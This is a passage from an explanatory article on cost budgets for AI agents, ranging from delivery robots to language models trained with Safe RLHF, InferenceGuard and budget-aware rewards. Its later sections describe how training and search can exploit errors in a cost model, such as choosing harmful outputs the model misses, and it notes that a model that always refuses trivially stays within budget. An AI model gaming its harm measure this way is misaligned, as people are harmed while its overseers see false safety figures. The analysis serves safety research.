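The comparison can also miscount the total harm when two agents cause the same harm. Suppose one robot leaves a parcel on the stairs and another bumps into it, breaking it. The parcel would have survived if either robot had done nothing, so the one breakage is counted in full against both. Now suppose two robots hit a vase at the same moment, and either blow alone would have broken it. The vase would still have broken if either robot had done nothing, so the breakage is counted against neither.

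### Budgets that start again

If a budget resets after each run, the total harm it allows grows with the number of runs. With a budget of 1.25 broken things per day, one robot working for a thousand days is allowed to break 1,250 things on average, as many as a thousand robots working for one day. The company can also loosen the limit by changing what counts as a run. If each delivery is a separate run with its own budget of 1.25, the robot can make every delivery fast, and ten fast deliveries break two things on average.

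To keep a thousand rounds within 600 expected breakages, the company has to set the budget at 0.6 per round, which allows two fast deliveries in every three rounds. The expected total can't go below 500, because even careful rounds break 0.5 things each on average. If the company has not fixed the number of rounds in advance, no positive budget per round limits the total. Similarly, eighty robots allowed 1.25 expected breakages each can together reach a limit of 100, and an eighty-first can take the fleet over it.

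The alternative is a single budget for the whole fleet, from which every robot's harm is subtracted. The robots must then share information before they act. Otherwise, with one breakage left under a hard limit, two robots could each see that one more is allowed, set off together and break two things. To prevent this, each robot would have to reserve a unit of the budget before setting out and return it if nothing broke. With 20 units left, at most 20 robots could carry parcels at once.

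Some harms appear only when effects are combined. Suppose ten robots each park in front of a different one of a hall's ten exits. If each robot is judged separately, with the other exits open, it has blocked only one way out and people can still leave. Together, the robots have trapped everyone inside. If they arrive one after another, a measure of lost options assigns very little of the harm to the first nine and nearly all of it to the last.

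### Who chooses the limit?

The budget d is an input to the mathematics. Ray and colleagues leave the choice of d to the human designer, and Safety Gym supplies costs without thresholds. But the designer is often not the person harmed. For example, a delivery company might accept breakages that its customers would not.

The agent can ask the people affected about its side effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that represents the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a rug is clean. The agent may change some features freely, and it asks its supervisor about others. It chooses its questions by minimax regret, which means it minimizes the largest possible loss from not knowing an answer. Suppose a robot may ask one question, and permission to cross a rug could raise its reward by 4, while permission to move a chair could raise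 it by 1. The robot should ask about the rug, because it would lose more reward by avoiding the rug needlessly.

Such answers divide side effects into permitted and forbidden ones, but a budget also needs a limit, such as how many muddy tracks are acceptable. The answers can still show which side effects should have a budget of zero. Krakovna and colleagues also note that the method depends on having a suitable list of features, so a kind of harm missing from the list will not prompt a question.

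An agent can also infer what people want from how they have left their surroundings. In a 2019 method, Shah and colleagues assume that people have already arranged the starting state to their liking, so an intact vase in a busy corridor suggests that they want it intact. This method takes none of the supervisor's time, but Krakovna and colleagues expect it to make the agent interfere when the surroundings change for reasons other than its own actions, as in the sushi restaurant.

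### Does a budget license harm?

A robot with a budget of 1.25 has no reason to break fewer than 1.25 things on average. One may object that the limit then acts as permission to break things, and that the robot will use the whole budget even for trivial gains.

Ray and colleagues offer a partial defence, arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for noise or for how close a robot comes to a wall, but much less so for breakages, because each broken vase matters equally to its owner. Their own measure of harm during training counts all costs, not just those above the limit, because, they say, equal costs usually mean equal risk.

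The designer can also charge for harm below the limit. With a price p per unit of harm, the problem becomes

maximise J(π) − p J_C(π)  subject to  J_C(π) ≤ d.

The penalty lowers harm only if it exceeds λ\*, the budget's multiplier when there is no penalty. For the original robot, any penalty below 13.3 changes nothing, because the 2 extra that each fast delivery earns still outweighs the penalty for its risk.

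A penalty per breakage makes more difference when some of the harm brings little reward. Suppose fast delivery earns 2 extra for each of four urgent parcels but only 0.5 extra for each of the other six. Under the budget alone, the robot delivers the four urgent parcels and one ordinary parcel fast, and breaks 1.25 things on average. With a penalty of 5 per breakage, the extra risk of a fast delivery subtracts 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 from the reward. That is less than the extra reward for an urgent parcel but more than the extra reward for an ordinary one, so the robot makes only four fast deliveries and expected breakages fall to 1.1. If the designer sets the penalty too low, at 2, every fast delivery is worthwhile again, but the budget still limits the robot to five.

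## Do cumulative budgets work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a payment system. A designer can give it a resource budget, which limits things like tool calls, time or money, or a harm budget, which limits damage. Agents can learn to keep to resource budgets fairly well, and software can count calls and euros exactly. But a person or program has to estimate harm, so a harm budget is only as reliable as that estimate.

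### Text and tool use as a CMDP

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat the prompt and the text written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. An episode is one response. A cost function scores the safety of the partial text at each step, while the reward comes only at the end. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. This makes a limit on every run much easier to meet than it was for the delivery robot, which could break something even on its most careful deliveries. If a short refusal has no cost, a model that always refuses is certain to stay within budget.

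When a language model uses tools, things outside the model again affect what happens next. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) treats everything the model writes in one turn, including its reasoning, as a single action. The environment carries out the action and returns a result. The agent sees that result but not the full state of the apps it is using, so its policy depends on the history of the episode. The cost of a turn can be fixed at 1, or it can be the number of tool calls or tokens. An episode ends when the agent declares the task complete or reaches the turn limit.

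### A learned cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which response is better. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked for separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. A full answer to someone who asks how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Workers also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues used these data to train a reward model R and a cost model C, and then trained the language model to

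maximise E[ R(x, y) ]  subject to  E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt and y is the whole response. They used a primal-dual loop that adjusted the multiplier according to the average cost.

Dai and colleagues applied this method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round on they added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. On test prompts, the share of responses that workers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. They also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. High and low penalties sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness for the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

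Each response here is a single step, and the budget limits the average cost across prompts rather than accumulated harm. The cost model gives harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs, so nine responses at −1 offset one at 9. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but settled for the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter condition.

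Dai and colleagues' training formula treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that a response is harmful, so a cost of 2 corresponds to about 88%. The cost therefore doesn't measure the amount of damage either. An obvious insult may have a higher cost than a subtly wrong drug dose if workers recognise the insult more reliably.

A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test responses as safe or unsafe, and identified the more harmful of two responses 70.44% of the time. Some of the error reflects disagreement among people, since the workers' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. The fall to 2.45% is based on human labels, so it is more convincing than the cost model's scores would be.

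### Changes since Safe RLHF

Later methods change the limit, the way of enforcing it, or both. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a constraint to a technique that learns directly from people's comparisons. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several others: HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, RAD constrains the distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

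*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also take images. It still alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, with the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C,

where α is a step size and J_C is the estimated excess cost. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but for small steps the change in λ is about αλ²J_C. A multiplier of 0.1 therefore responds to a given violation a hundred times more slowly than a multiplier of 1. If a model has stayed within its limit for a long time and λ has become small, the loop will be slow to react when harm rises again.

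### Tracking the budget as the model writes

InferenceGuard, a method by Ji and colleagues, adds the remaining budget to the state, as Sauté RL does, but does not change the language model's weights. It samples several short continuations of the text, keeps the best ones and repeats until the response is complete. A small network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state and the remaining budget to predict whether the finished response will be within budget and how well it will do the task. The method heavily penalizes continuations that the critic predicts will go over budget. If every sample fails, it blocks the tokens that appeared at each position in the failed samples and samples again.

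With a budget of 10 per response, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B and 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, stayed within the limit. Ji and colleagues also added Lagrangian penalties to competing methods. Some had a reasonable average cost, but all exceeded the budget on some responses and were needlessly cautious when the answer was already safe. This agrees with the earlier results on robots, where limiting the average did little to control individual runs.

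Ji and colleagues prove their almost-sure guarantee only for an ideal version of the method. In that version, as in the theory behind Sauté RL, going over budget has an infinite penalty, and some policy must be able to stay within budget. The working system has a finite penalty, an approximate critic and a limited number of samples, and about one Alpaca response in eleven went over budget. The proof also assumes costs are never negative, so a designer who uses a cost model like the one from Dai and colleagues would first have to remove the negative scores.

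Even a perfect version would guarantee only that the cost model's total stays below 10. Ji and colleagues measured compliance using Dai and colleagues' cost model rather than human labels, so the 100% figure does not show that people would find every response harmless.

Searching through many responses can also let more of the cost model's mistakes into the output. Suppose the cost model passes 14% of harmful responses as safe, and its mistakes are independent. If ten of the candidate responses to a prompt are harmful, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. If that response also looks the most helpful, the search will choose it.

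The budget restarts with each response, so a conversation with fifty responses may accumulate a cost of 500. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, to future work.

### Agents that see their remaining budget

Lamb and colleagues study resource budgets that cover a whole task. The prompt states the total budget, and after each turn the environment adds the amount left to the text the agent reads. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a gridworld described in text. The budgets limited turns, tool calls or tokens in AppWorld, and only turns in BabyAI. Each trained model handled one kind of resource but many budget sizes.

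They compared eleven training objectives. These are the rewards that four of them give, with Dual's learned penalty at its maximum:

| Rule | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Success 10% over | Success at twice the budget | Failure at twice the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.24 | −0.76 |
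| Dual | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −1 |

Dual keeps a separate multiplier for each budget size. With one multiplier for all of them, an agent could exceed small budgets and compensate by staying under large ones.

Showing models their budget was not enough without training. With 36 turns, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller model completed 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but agents still often overspent. The better budget-based rewards improved both success within budget and compliance. Dual came closest to the best rule, with an average gap of 2.92 percentage points. Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often but was 6.00 points behind the best rule, perhaps because agents became hesitant near the limit.

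Gate and Gate-Neg do not penalise a large overrun more than a small one, yet their agents' overruns were comparatively small. In theory, a flat penalty gives an agent an incentive to go further over a limit it has already broken, but this may therefore matter less when the agent has learned to aim for the limit. Stopping training runs at the limit gave worse results than letting them continue for no reward. Letting runs continue is safe when the limit is on tokens, because extra tokens do no damage, but a designer could do the same with a limit on harm only in a simulator.

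The agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. The larger model was trained on AppWorld with budgets of 10 to 29 turns, and the better rules kept their advantage in tests with budgets of 4 to 36 turns. The advantage carried over to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training. The new token budgets all fell between those used in training, and Lamb and colleagues did not test new budgets on BabyAI.

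Some of the savings came from doing more in each turn. With a budget of ten turns, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 tool calls per turn, while agents trained only on success made about one at every budget. In BabyAI, an agent that combines several moves in one turn makes them all before it sees any result. A tight limit on turns can encourage an agent to act without checking, much as a time limit pushes the delivery robot towards fast deliveries.

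Most comparisons used a single training run, and the prompts included advice on saving resources, so the effect of showing the budget by itself is unclear. No rule produced perfect compliance. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs an external cutoff, which is easy to build for anything software can count.

### A web agent with several costs

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets for requests, page delays and failed operations, each with its own multiplier, and adds a penalty for tail risk. The paper reports that task completion rose from 72.3% without constraints to 80.5% with all of them, and that the failure rate fell from 18.2% to 12.5%.

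The evidence that the budgets caused this is weak. Ma and colleagues give the request limit as 12 in one place and 35 in another, and the unconstrained agent made only 10 to 12 requests per task, which meets either limit. The limit on average delay was 600 milliseconds, but delays rose from 500–600 to 600–700 milliseconds when the budgets were the only constraint. Ma and colleagues don't name a language model or public benchmark for their tests, or report how often runs exceeded a budget.

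### Shielding an agent that learns from its history

An agent that uses in-context reinforcement learning adapts to a new task by reading a record of its earlier attempts, without any change to its parameters. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a shield that checks such an agent's actions against its remaining budget. Several trained networks estimate the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If that estimate exceeds the remaining budget by x, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻ˣ.

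This weighting discourages harmful actions but does not forbid them, and its strength depends on the units used to measure harm. Suppose the delivery robot has 0.25 of its budget left and six deliveries to make. A careful delivery now leads to an expected total of 0.30 breakages and a fast one to 0.45, so the weights are 0.95 and 0.82. A robot that was equally likely to choose either speed before weighting would still go fast 46% of the time. If the designer counted each breakage as 100 instead of 1, the robot would almost never go fast.

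Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five simulated navigation and running tasks, not on language models. After the first few episodes, it matched or lowered average harm on all five tasks and earned more reward on four. On the fifth, it reduced harm by 81% and reward by 39%. On two navigation tasks, the shielded agent initially did more harm than the unshielded one, which matters if early harm is permanent. Average harm also exceeded some budgets close to zero. The mathematical results allow for the networks' errors, and Kwon and colleagues state that these results do not certify the safety of the whole system in operation.

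### When the count of harm is wrong

The experiments differ in what they limit and in how they measure it:

| Work | What the budget limits | How the cost is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Harmful text, on average | Learned cost model, with human labels as a check |
| Ji and colleagues | Harmful text, per response | Learned cost model |
| Lamb and colleagues | Turns, tool calls or tokens | Exact count |
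| Ma and colleagues | Requests, delays and failures | Counts and timings, with chosen weights for failures |
| Kwon and colleagues | Simulated safety costs | Exact past cost from the simulator, estimated future cost |

An agent with a resource budget knows how much is left, even if it misjudges how much it will need. In the real world, an agent with a harm budget may also be wrong about how much is left, because it can miss some of the harm it causes. Suppose the delivery robot's camera misses 40% of breakages. Ten fast deliveries break two things on average, but the camera records only 1.2, so the robot appears to be within its budget of 1.25 and has no reason to slow down.

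Small, consistent errors in harm estimates add up as an agent takes more steps. Over 10,000 tool calls, underestimating the harm of each call by just 0.01 makes the total too low by 100. Larger errors of about 0.1 per call, in random directions, mostly cancel and typically leave the total off by about 10.

Training can also favour actions whose harm the cost model underestimates. Suppose two ways of doing a task earn the same reward, but one has a recorded cost of 1 and does 1 unit of harm, while the other has a recorded cost of 0.2 and does 2 units. Any positive multiplier favours the second, and a tighter budget usually increases its advantage by raising the multiplier. Reviewers can detect the problem by checking a random sample of episodes by hand, if they can recognise the harm.

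A designer can sometimes use a resource budget to limit harm without a learned model to estimate that harm. If a payment tool refuses any payment above €50 and the agent can use it at most twenty times, the agent can't spend more than €1,000 through it. This works only if the tool itself limits what one call can do. A limit of twenty commands gives little protection if a single command can delete a company's database.
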